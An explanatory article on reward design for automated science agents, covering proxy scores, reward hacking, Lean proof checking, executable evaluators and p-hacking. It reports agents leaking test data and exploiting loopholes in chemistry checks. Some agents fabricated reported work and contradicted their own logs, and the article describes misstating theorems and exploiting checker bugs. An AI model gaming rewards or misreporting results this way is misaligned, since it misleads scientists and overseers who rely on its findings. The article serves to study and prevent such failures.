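# Reward design and gaming risks for automated scientific discovery agents

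## What a discovery agent is and what it is rewarded for

A discovery agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of scientific research, such as forming hypotheses, running experiments and reporting results, with little human supervision. Most of today's agents run on large language models (LLMs), the text-producing networks behind chatbots, which developers connect to a code interpreter, a literature search and sometimes laboratory machines. The agent proposes a hypothesis, runs an experiment that could count against it, analyses the data, and then either repeats these steps with a revised hypothesis or writes a paper.

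This loop includes a score. Developers may train the agent on it, use it to steer the agent's search, or use it to pick which outputs to keep, and in any of these roles the score is a reward. People want research to produce findings that are new and true. Nothing measures that directly, so the reward is nearly always a proxy, a measurable signal used in its place, such as accuracy on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models), a reviewer's grade, or a statistically significant result. Designing rewards for discovery agents is largely a matter of choosing proxies that remain accurate even when an agent works hard to raise them.

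The ambition to automate science predates language models. In 2009 *The Automation of Science* introduced Adam, a "Robot Scientist" that generated hypotheses about the functions of yeast genes and tested them with laboratory automation. Its builders then confirmed the conclusions by hand. According to the University of Cambridge's *Rusty C3PO*, human biologists had helped build the logical model of yeast metabolism that Adam used as background knowledge, and had designed the basic format of its experiments. The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners released in 2024, went from idea to finished manuscript in machine learning, where experiments are programs. It still relied on code templates that people had written, but its 2025 successor did not.

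### One run, from idea to paper

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes how that successor system produced a paper for a workshop on negative results and unexpected findings at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Given this theme, the system generated about twenty research ideas, then about twenty more after the researchers changed the prompt to favour real-world applications. It could search a literature database to check whether an idea was already taken. The researchers picked three of the roughly forty ideas.

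For each idea, the system then runs a tree search. Each node is one experiment, consisting of a plan, a script, the results, the plots and some automated criticism of them. If the script crashes, or a model that reads images finds the plots unclear or misleading, the system labels the node "buggy" and may try to repair it. Otherwise it may refine the experiment. An LLM chooses which working node to build on, based on performance figures, the course of training and the quality of the plots. The search has four stages: a working prototype, tuning of settings, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributed. At the end of each stage, an LLM picks the best node as the starting point for the next. The system repeats the chosen experiments with different random seeds to get an average and a spread, and then writes the manuscript.

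The researchers ran this whole process several times per idea, read the manuscripts, and submitted the best one for each. Nobody edited the code or the text. One of the three submissions got scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance at a workshop. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, according to Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. The team withdrew the paper, as they had arranged beforehand. The withdrawn paper reported that a training penalty meant to help networks recombine familiar pieces did not help, but the team inspected the code and found that roughly 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets.

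People chose the ideas and manuscripts, an LLM chose the experiments, and reviewers chose the papers. None of them could look up whether the paper's claim was true, so each relied on signs that tend to accompany truth, such as a clean plot or a coherent argument.

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a research idea from a human, reviews the literature, runs experiments and writes a report. During the experiments, the system keeps a small pool of its best programs, edits one of them, and has an LLM score the new version from 0 to 1 on how closely the code and its output match the research plan. This score is the proxy, and programs that score high stay in the pool. This is a sensible way to get working code, but a program can get a high score by closely following a poor plan.

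### What agents do at the end of 2026

Discovery systems have since grown larger. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a running population of ten thousand research agents that compete for computing time through grant proposals and independent review. Their only instruction was to improve the pretraining of language models, the first and longest phase of training. One of the agents' labs reported a way to reach the same quality with about 30% less computing, but the labs that tested the result do not yet agree on it.

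Agents also work with physical equipment. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected a GPT model to a robot-run laboratory, where it designed and revised biology experiments. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), agents carried out a calibration study, from choosing the question to assessing the results, within limits that people had set. A separate safety agent had to approve experiments before they ran.

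Ratings of an agent's output depend heavily on who grades it. *ScientistTwo* (Pfister, 2026) presents a system that goes through the full research cycle without human intervention, and AI reviewers rated its papers higher on average than human-written papers from top conferences. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test. Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, provided unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and the conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine leading agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed a check of basic integrity, most often because the paper reported work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own logs. The check was harsh, since a single failed item was enough to fail a paper. GPT-6 Astra was both the automated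 grader and the best-performing author (11 of its 15 papers passed the integrity check), so the ranking of the agents is less reliable than the overall result.

*ScientistTwo* used a reviewer's rating, whereas Lee and colleagues compared each manuscript with the code and logs behind it. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### A hypothesis test and a p-value

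Many proxies in science rest on a hypothesis test. For example, suppose an agent has invented a new training method and tests whether it produces a better model than the old method. It gives both models the same exam. On most questions, both models are right or both are wrong, so those questions don't show which is better. On the other 20, only one model is right, and the new model is right on 15 of them.

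If the method makes no difference, each of the 20 contested questions is a coin flip. Of the 1,048,576 equally likely sequences of 20 flips, 21,700 contain 15 or more heads, which is about 2.1%. This is the p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. (Counting lopsided results in either direction would double it to 4.1%.) Many fields call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05. With fourteen wins, the p-value would have been 5.8%, which is above that threshold.

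The 2.1% alone doesn't give the probability that the method is useless, which depends on how plausible the method was before the test. The 2.1% also applies only if this was the only test. If the agent tries twenty useless methods, each with 20 contested questions of its own, the chance that at least one wins 15 or more is about 34%.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In AI, the law operates through reward hacking, which means raising the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a well-known case in which a program that was supposed to win a boat race drove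 in circles collecting power-ups because they earned points.

In the system described in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an LLM proposes ideas for improving how language models are trained, and an automated pipeline turns each idea into code, runs it and returns a score. On one task, the score measured how well a small language model predicted the next piece of text. Several times during early development, the modified code let the small model see the text it was supposed to predict, which raised the score without improving the model. Si and colleagues then locked the evaluation settings and made the model predict one piece at a time.

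None of this requires an intent to deceive. An agent that tries twenty useless methods and keeps the one that scores best by chance raises its reward without discovering anything, even if its code contains no cheating.

### Four places where a reward acts

The same proxy can do different damage depending on where it is used. Benchmark accuracy, for example, can be used to steer a search. In one of Si and colleagues' tasks, the goal was to find a better way of training a small model to do mathematics within a fixed time. In each round, an LLM proposed some new ideas and some variations on ideas that had beaten the baseline. Within ten rounds, the best idea reached 69.4% accuracy, against 48.0% for the baseline and 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford class with the same assignment. Most of that gain is probably real. But 69.4% is the top score among 500 ideas, all measured on the same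 questions, so some of it may be luck or a fit to those questions. Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning ideas carry over to other datasets or larger models. Searches can also get stuck. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), a study of AI-driven search on computer-systems problems, attributes roughly half of the failures to the search itself. In these cases the code ran, but the search stopped making progress, for instance because it had settled too early on one strategy. Ha (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, likewise describes fully autonomous agents as short-sighted hill-climbers. This harm is mostly limited to one project, since the next search starts afresh.

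*Training* is different because it changes the agent itself. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Si and colleagues did this with the same accuracy score. The average idea improved from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, but the best idea in each round got no better. The change in the agent was clearest on their other task, predicting text, where two simple tweaks accounted for 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 of 128 by the end. Code that failed to run earned zero, which favored easy ideas. Nobody made a false claim, but the ideas became less novel. The preference for simple tweaks is now in the weights, so it would carry over to any later project. Researchers are building more training environments of this kind. *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (2026) presents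 a framework that turns open scientific datasets into exercises with automatic checks.

When an agent chooses which results to report based on accuracy, its paper can mislead even if it ran every experiment properly, because readers see only the best results and not the others they were chosen from. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found that both The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory selected experiments this way while able to see the test-set results.

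*Outside acceptance* covers publication, leaderboards and funding. If high accuracy gets papers accepted, developers will keep the systems that achieve it and use them on topics where they score well. Other scientists will build on these papers, and by then the developers can no longer contain any error in them. Correcting it will take other people's time.

### Why rewards for discovery may pay for false findings

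The general worry can be put as a short argument.

1. A reward can depend only on what is observable when it is paid.
2. The truth of most findings is not observable at that time.
3. Optimisation finds ways to raise the observable signal without truth, wherever these are cheaper than finding something true.
4. So rewards for discovery tend to pay for some false findings.

Few people would deny the opening premise, but it leaves open the option of waiting for a verdict before giving the reward. Waiting would slow training severely. Si and colleagues' mathematics run went through 40 rounds of 256 ideas, more than ten thousand scored proposals, and each round had to finish before the next could begin. If each round had to wait six months for its verdicts, the same run would take twenty years.

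Whether a claim can be checked before the agent is rewarded depends on the field. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, say that a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts a proof or returns a detailed error within seconds. They don't dispute claims of autonomous discovery in formally checked mathematics. In materials science, a standard quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and returns only a proxy for whether a material is stable, while an attempt to make the material can take months and gives a result that needs interpreting. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, draws the same contrast for biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Machine learning falls somewhere between, since experiments are quick but the labs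 in Asaria and colleagues' society still can't agree on the 30% saving.

The premise about optimisation is the most contested. Rogero's review finds mixed results on whether more capable models hack their rewards more often, although their hacks become more sophisticated. Some encouraging evidence comes from *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), which summarises a twelve-week experiment in which agents shared a preprint server and reviewed one another's work. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. But anyone could check those claims by running the code, so a false one was unlikely to last. The result therefore fits the premise as worded, which predicts trouble only where it is easier to fake a result than to find one.

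This conclusion is compatible with a reward that might produce many true findings for each false one, as may well have happened in Si and colleagues' search. The ratio depends on how many of the hypotheses an agent tries are true, how easily the false ones pass the test, and how much effort checking takes.

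## What can settle a scientific claim, and how long it takes

The ground truth about a claim is whether it is true, as settled by a proof, measurement or outcome that the claimant does not control. A verifier is a procedure that checks a claim and returns a verdict. Developers can only reward verdicts, and a verdict can differ from the truth for two reasons. The verifier may make a mistake, as when a contaminated sample gives a false reading, or it may correctly check something slightly different from what the agent claimed. Suppose an agent claims that a training method makes models better at mathematics, and the verifier reports the accuracy of a model trained this way on 500 exam questions. The reported accuracy can be correct even if the claim is false, because the method may help only with those questions.

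The table orders claims roughly by how long a verdict takes.

| Kind of claim | Typical wait | What the verifier checks | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formally stated theorem | Seconds to hours | Whether each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic | Whether the formal statement says what the author meant, and whether it matters |
| Performance of a program | Minutes to hours | The score on a fixed test | Whether the gain carries over to other data or larger systems |
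| Laboratory result | Days to months | An instrument's reading | What the reading means, and whether other laboratories would get it too |
| Clinical or field outcome | Months to decades | What happened to a sample of patients, animals or plots | Whether chance produced the difference, and who else it applies to |
| Claims that may never be settled | No known date | Indirect evidence, if any | The claim itself |

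Slower checks usually give less certain results, but not always. The 1954 field trial of the Salk polio vaccine took about a year and left little doubt that the vaccine worked. An agent can measure a program's running time in a second, but it may get a different time on the next run.

### Machine-checked proofs

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. If the kernel has no bugs, any proof it accepts is a valid proof of the formal statement, even if its author is untrustworthy. This makes the kernel about as good a verifier as a reward can use.

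The weak point of a proof checked in Lean is the formal statement, which may not match the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It asserts that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any power n of 3 or more. Lean compiles this statement, which looks right but is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

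This slip is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. Slips that make a statement true and easy to prove are the ones to worry about. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. If an agent left out the condition on p + 2, it would only have to prove Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, and its proof would pass.

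An expert can usually spot such a slip by reading the statement, but some statements are very long. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. According to Xena, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's statement means, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is decent evidence because a random mistake in a definition would probably make the theorem false. It would be weaker if the agent that wrote the definitions were rewarded for finishing the proof.

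#### The 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, on 372 open problems. Xena estimated that around 45% included some Lean code. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 42% with a complete Lean certificate, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that in about 38 of 290 cases, or about one in eight, the Lean code didn't state the paper's main theorem, so the presence of Lean code didn't guarantee that Lean had checked the main result. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had presented the code as accompanying the papers and had never claimed that it always covered the main theorem.

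OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code, but three papers are too few to show that Lean keeps errors out. Even if errors had nothing to do with Lean, three independent withdrawals would all fall among the 55% of papers without code about 17% of the time, and these three came from a single mistake. Lean's kernel gives a better reason to trust the checked papers, since a sign error in a formal proof would normally stop it from compiling.

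The strongest cases combine a checked proof with a short statement of what was proved. One of the manuscripts proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are spaced, has no zeros in a region that earlier work could not rule out. Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement would be hard to rig because it is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematics library.

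The slow part is now the checking that people do. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Experts need much longer to read hundreds of formal statements, and according to Xena, many of the checks were still not done in mid-November. Compiling a proof can also require a more powerful computer. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the blogger's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores.

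#### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is software, and AI agents are good at finding its bugs. After two rounds of such bugs in August 2026, Lean's developers added four more kernels so that users can check the same proof with several programs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, written largely by Claude, that comes with a proof of its own consistency. That proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but not in the compiler that builds it.

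A reward-hacking agent might in principle exploit a kernel bug to "prove" something false. Breitner, who supervised the work on the verified kernel, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) never having seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. Misstated theorems look like the bigger risk for now, since they require no bug.

A proof check also doesn't measure whether a theorem is important. An agent given one point per checked theorem could collect points indefinitely by proving that 1 + 1 = 2, that 1 + 2 = 3, and so on. OpenAI's model avoided this because people gave it a list of problems that mathematicians already cared about.

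### Executable scores

For many problems, the quickest way to settle a claim is to run a program. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, is the best-known system built on this idea. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a function that runs any candidate program and returns one or more scores. An LLM proposes edits based on earlier programs and their scores. The evaluator scores the edited programs, and the good ones join a pool that the next round draws from.

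Sometimes the score is enough to settle the claim. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to place 593 equal spheres in eleven-dimensional space so that they all touch a central sphere without overlapping, one more than the previous record. The claim is only that such an arrangement exists, so an evaluator can fully verify it by computing the distances.

Usually the score is a stand-in for the real goal, and the search finds solutions that raise the score without meeting that goal. Google Cloud's guidance for AlphaEvolve users, *Reward hacking prevention*, describes three ways this happens.

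If the score is a weighted sum, the search may raise one part and ignore the rest. Suppose a program's score is its accuracy, from 0 to 1, plus its speed-up over the old version. A program that gets every answer wrong but runs ten times faster scores 10, while one that is perfectly accurate and twice as fast scores 3. Google Cloud advises lowering the weight of the part that dominates, which may take two or three trial runs to get right.

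Penalties can fail in a similar way. If breaking a constraint gains 5 points and the penalty is 2, breaking it still raises the score by 3. The guidance recommends a much larger penalty and, if that isn't enough, an instruction that solutions violating the constraint are invalid regardless of score. Having the evaluator reject such solutions would be safer still, because a search might find a violation that gains more than the penalty, however large it is.

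The last problem is an input that makes the evaluator return a wrong number, for instance through a rounding error or leaked test data. Google Cloud suggests fixing random seeds and then checking the winners on held-out data. Both steps are needed because fixed seeds make scores repeatable but also let the search overfit to them, and only fresh data can reveal that. The guidance also includes defences against programs that tamper with the scoring code.

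#### Training on execution results

When Si and colleagues trained a model on execution scores, as described earlier, its ideas improved on average but became less varied, and its best idea did not improve. Neither problem can be detected from the average score alone.

On the mathematics task, the average idea scored well below the unmodified baseline even after training, so proposing no change would have scored higher. The average was so low partly because failed code scored zero. A model could therefore raise it just by proposing ideas that were less likely to crash, and this appears to be much of what happened. Ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, and the model's reasoning got shorter during training.

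An idea could also get a zero because of the model that wrote its code. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet implemented its own ideas for this task, 84% of them ran, compared with 42% when GPT-5 implemented Sonnet's ideas. An idea's reward therefore depended heavily on which model coded it, and an ambitious idea could earn nothing because that model couldn't implement it.

The score was also generous because it was the highest accuracy the small model reached at any point during training. A run whose accuracy fluctuates is more likely to reach a high peak by luck than a steady run with the same typical accuracy.

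The scores were still useful. On the text-prediction task, the original goal was to reach a set quality as fast as possible. Si and colleagues instead rewarded the quality reached after 25 minutes, so that every run took equally long. When they tested the winner of the search on the original goal, it took 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the baseline. Optimizing the proxy had also improved the result on the original goal, although the human record was 2.1 minutes.

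To keep the ideas varied, the team tried showing the model its earlier attempts, rewarding length, and penalising similarity. The team saw no clear gains in the first rounds and stopped early, so these remedies remain largely untested.

### Laboratory results

Chemistry and materials science have few quick tests that can settle a claim, so developers who want to train models on chemistry often replace laboratory tests with computer checks. The nonprofit FutureHouse did this for ether0, a 2025 model that answers chemistry questions with molecules. Andrew White, one of FutureHouse's founders, has described how the model exploited loopholes in the checks. Asked for a molecule with given numbers of atoms, it wrote long chains of nitrogen atoms, which satisfied the check but would be extremely hard to make. Asked for a way to make a molecule from purchasable ingredients, it added ones such as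 nitrogen gas that took no part in the reaction. Each time the team added a rule to close a loophole, the model found another. Its answers met the rules as written, but the rules left out requirements that chemists take for granted, such as that every ingredient should have a role in the reaction.

Real experiments remove this problem but add another, which is that somebody has to interpret the measurements. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, mixes powders, heats them and examines the product with X-rays. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported in Nature that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. Crystals scatter X-rays in a pattern that depends on how their atoms are arranged, and software matched the patterns to the predicted compounds.

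In a 2024 paper in PRX Energy, Josh Leeman and colleagues examined the products one by one and concluded that the work had discovered no new materials. Their main complaints were that the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable and that the predictions assumed each element sits in its own fixed place in the crystal. In real materials, different elements often share places at random. They argued that about two thirds of the supposedly new compounds were probably disordered materials that chemists already knew.

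Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, conceded that a human could analyse the patterns more carefully, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. This is a fair defence of the robots, which did choose recipes and make samples without help, but it gives less support to the claim that the compounds were new. Both sides agreed that the laboratory had made materials but disagreed about what they were. A training reward based on the number of new compounds would have encouraged overlooking disorder.

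Bisht and colleagues show how far predictions outnumber experiments, using the example of GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. By the time GNoME was published, other researchers had independently made 736 of them, or about one in 3,000. GNoME checked its predictions by calculating whether the structures would be stable. A later review found that the overwhelming majority of the proposed structures it examined were not new, not useful in practice, or not possible to make with current technology.

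### Clinical and field outcomes

Zitnik describes feedback in biomedicine as sparse, delayed and noisy. It is sparse because each test is expensive, so an agent that could score ten thousand programs may get only a handful of experiments. Some of the delay is unavoidable, because finding out whether a treatment improves five-year survival takes at least five years.

Noise is the least obvious of the three. Suppose a drug raises the chance of recovery from 50% to 60%, a valuable improvement. In a trial with 20 patients on the drug and 20 without it, the treated group would do worse about one time in five by chance. With 200 patients in each group, that would happen about one time in fifty. Rewards based on small trials would therefore often penalize an agent for a correct claim, but larger trials cost more and take longer.

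Researchers shorten the wait by using surrogate endpoints, measurements that tend to correlate with the outcome that matters. But a treatment can improve the surrogate while making the outcome worse. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with more of these were more likely to die. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, patients who took the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those who took the placebo. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, so an agent rewarded for that would have kept recommending them.

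Laboratory tests on cells or animals are surrogates of the same sort. An agent can use them to decide which ideas to drop sooner than a trial would allow, but a good result in a dish does not show what will happen in a person.

### Claims that may never be settled

Some claims can't be settled because the evidence is gone. Claims about the exact cause of a particular extinction may be among them. Far more often, a test is possible but nobody will pay for it. This is probably true of most of GNoME's two million predictions, and of the findings of many ordinary papers that no one will try to repeat. In both cases, the agent's reward must either rest on indirect signs, such as a reviewer's opinion, or use a scheme for assigning reward when the truth comes late or never.

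Developers can also avoid the problem by working on questions with quick answers. Bisht and colleagues worry that this is already happening. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6%. The shrinkage is small, and the analysis doesn't show how much of it comes from a preference for questions that are easy to score. But rewarding only quick verdicts would encourage that preference.

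### The objection that the goal keeps shifting

Bisht and colleagues also object to fixing an agent's goal in advance. They think the right reward changes as an investigation turns up new information, so a single fixed score, however well designed, can't fit research.

Their example is a search for a solid material that could replace the liquid in a battery. Suppose the agent earns a reward when simulation and experiment agree, and a candidate conducts far worse in the laboratory than the simulation predicted. The agent may drop the candidate because it scores badly. A good scientist would ask what the simulation had left out, such as resistance at the boundaries between crystal grains, and might learn more from this failure than from several successes.

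Some evidence suggests that agents handle such moments poorly. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of more than 25,000 agent runs, in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26% of cases. This shows a weakness in the agents, but not that a fixed score caused it.

The objection also confuses the final goal with the next step. Suppose the agent is scored on how long it takes to produce a working battery, and it plans ten month-long syntheses, all chosen with the same simulation. It could first spend a month checking the simulation. If the simulation has a 5% chance of being badly wrong, the expected waste from skipping the check is half a month, so the check isn't worth it. After the surprising result, that chance might be 50%. The expected waste is then five months, so the agent should stop and check, even though it is still scored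 the same way.

A fixed score can cope with surprises if it measures something close to what people finally want, but such scores are slow to obtain. Nobody knows how long the battery will take until someone has built it, and the quick substitute, agreement between simulation and experiment, is the kind of score that goes wrong when something unexpected happens. For most research, then, the shifting-goal objection is another form of the problem of delay.

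A fixed score can miss a result that changes what people want. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with a symmetry that the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. The discovery eventually won a Nobel Prize, but a score for developing better alloys would have given it no credit. Somebody has to be able to notice such a result and change the goal. Letting the agent change the goal is risky because it could choose one that its results already meet.

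Bisht and colleagues suggest that an agent should keep an explicit record of its beliefs and choose the experiment expected to teach it the most. This rule is also fixed, though the experiments it favours change with every result. If it were used as a reward, an agent that reports its own beliefs could game it by claiming to have been less sure at the start, which would make it appear to have learned more.

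## Why rewarding positive results produces false findings

When it takes years to learn whether a claim is true, the easiest thing to reward is a positive result, meaning one that supports the hypothesis, usually with a p-value below 0.05. That threshold limits the share of false hypotheses that pass the test to one in twenty. It doesn't limit the share of positive results that are false, though many people read it that way. If an agent tests mostly false hypotheses, its false positive results can outnumber its true ones.

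### How many positive findings are true

The positive predictive value is the share of reported positive findings that are true. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, derived it from the base rate (the share of tested hypotheses that are true), the power and the significance level. Power is the probability that a test comes out positive if the hypothesis is true, and the significance level, usually 0.05, is that probability if the hypothesis is false.

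Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 5% are true, with a power of 0.8 and a level of 0.05. Of the 50 true hypotheses, 40 pass. Of the 950 false ones, 47.5 pass on average. That makes 87.5 positive findings, and 46% of them are true. In general:

positive predictive value = (base rate × power) ÷ (base rate × power + (1 − base rate) × significance level)

More than half of the agent's findings in this example are false because true hypotheses were rare, even though the agent did nothing wrong. At this power and significance level, a positive finding is more likely true than false only if more than about 6% of the tested hypotheses are true.

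Low statistical power increases the share of positive findings that are false. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 0.24 and did not improve over the period. With that power, the agent would find only 12 of its 50 true hypotheses, and 20% of its positive findings would be true.

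Now suppose the agent runs ten independent analyses of each false hypothesis and reports any that passes. Each false hypothesis then has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, chance of passing at least once, so about 381 of the 950 become findings. If the number of true positives stays at 40, only about 10% of the findings are true. (Running ten analyses of each true hypothesis as well would let nearly all 50 through, but would raise that share only to 12%.) At one point per positive finding, the agent's reward rises from 87.5 to about 421, and all of the extra points come from false findings.

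Ten analyses of the same data usually overlap, so the real false-positive rate would be somewhat below 40%. But an agent could run more than ten, which would raise the rate.

Larger samples don't solve this. Ioannidis added a term for bias, the share of results that should have been negative but are published as positive. Suppose this share is 10% in the example and chance errors never occur. The agent would still report 95 false findings along with its 50 true ones.

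Critics dispute Ioannidis's claim that most published research findings are false. Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but they called the proof partly circular because the model limits every study to modest evidence at most. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the equations work with any significance level, and that the examples in the original paper ranged from 0.1% true to 85% true. The dispute is mostly about which numbers to put into the formula. Nobody can observe a field's base rate directly, and a developer who rewards an agent for positive results doesn't know the agent's base rate either.

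### P-hacking and its relatives

Several practices produce false findings without anyone inventing data. Suppose an agent has data from a trial of a sleep supplement and earns a reward if it reports a significant effect.

P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting those that give the wanted result without mentioning the others. The agent might compare total sleep, time taken to fall asleep and mood the next day, each with and without unusual participants, and report only the comparison that was statistically significant.

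The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken use the phrase "garden of forking paths" for a less obvious problem, in which the agent runs a single test but chooses it after looking at the data. For example, it notices that older people slept longer on the supplement, so it tests older people. If younger people had slept longer, it would have tested them instead. The p-value is misleading because it doesn't account for the tests the agent would have run on different data.

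Hypothesising after the results are known, or HARKing, means writing up a result as if the agent had predicted it. If the introduction presents the benefit for older people as a prediction, readers will trust it as much as a real prediction that came true.

Publication bias is a preference for publishing positive results. If twenty laboratories each run one honest trial of a useless supplement, about one will get a significant result by chance. If journals publish only that one, readers will think the supplement works.

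Fraud means inventing or altering data, or knowingly misreporting what happened. Every number in a p-hacked paper can be correct, and rerunning the reported analysis will give the same answer, so checks for fabricated data will miss p-hacking. The line between p-hacking and fraud is less clear when an author states outright that a hypothesis came before the data and it didn't.

Publication bias can do as much damage as p-hacking. Suppose ten agents each test all 1,000 hypotheses once, honestly and on fresh data, and a hypothesis counts as a discovery if any agent gets a positive result. This again produces about 50 true discoveries and 381 false ones. If the agents published all their results, readers could easily tell the true discoveries from the false ones, since a true hypothesis would pass about eight of its ten tests and a false one usually none or one.

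### The song that made people younger

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured how much ordinary analysis choices raise the false-positive rate. They generated 15,000 samples of random data with no real effect, starting with two groups of 20, and counted how often at least one of several reasonable analyses gave a p-value below 0.05.

| Choice left open | False-positive rate |
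|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Reporting either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| Adding 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjusting for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Dropping one of three groups | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

With all four choices open, 21.5% of false hypotheses still passed a stricter threshold of 0.01. If the agent in the earlier example had this much freedom, only about 8% of its positive findings would be true, even if every true hypothesis passed.

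Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to produce evidence for an impossible claim, that listening to a song makes people younger. They had 20 students listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, and asked for their dates of birth. After adjusting for their fathers' ages, they found that the students who heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger (p = 0.040).

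Every statement in that report was true, but the report was incomplete. The team had tested 34 students, including some who heard a children's song. The team had also asked many other questions, such as how old the students felt and what the square root of 100 is. It had checked for significance after about every ten students, with no plan for when to stop. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was 0.33.

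Simmons and colleagues proposed requiring authors to disclose all of this. They thought that most researchers p-hack without meaning to deceive, because when several analyses are defensible, people easily convince themselves that the one that gave a significant result is the right one.

### What happens when others repeat the work

In theory, replication can remove most false findings. The agent that ran ten analyses produced 40 true and 381 false findings. If someone else tested each of them once, honestly and on new data, about 32 true and 19 false ones would survive, raising the share of true findings from 10% to 63%. A second replication would raise it to 96%. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, made the same general point and cited a survey that shows how few findings can survive. Of 166 reported links between genes and common diseases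 that researchers had studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently.

Large projects have since tested how often published findings replicate. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported that about 36% of 100 psychology studies did. In 2018 a team led by Colin Camerer repeated 21 social-science experiments from Nature and Science, and about 60% replicated. In preclinical cancer research, scientists at the company Amgen confirmed the findings of only 6 of 53 landmark studies.

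The newest project is SCORE, a US defence research programme that involved 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports SCORE's tests of 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Some replications collected new data, and others used existing data that the original study had not used. Most were large, and the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original one.

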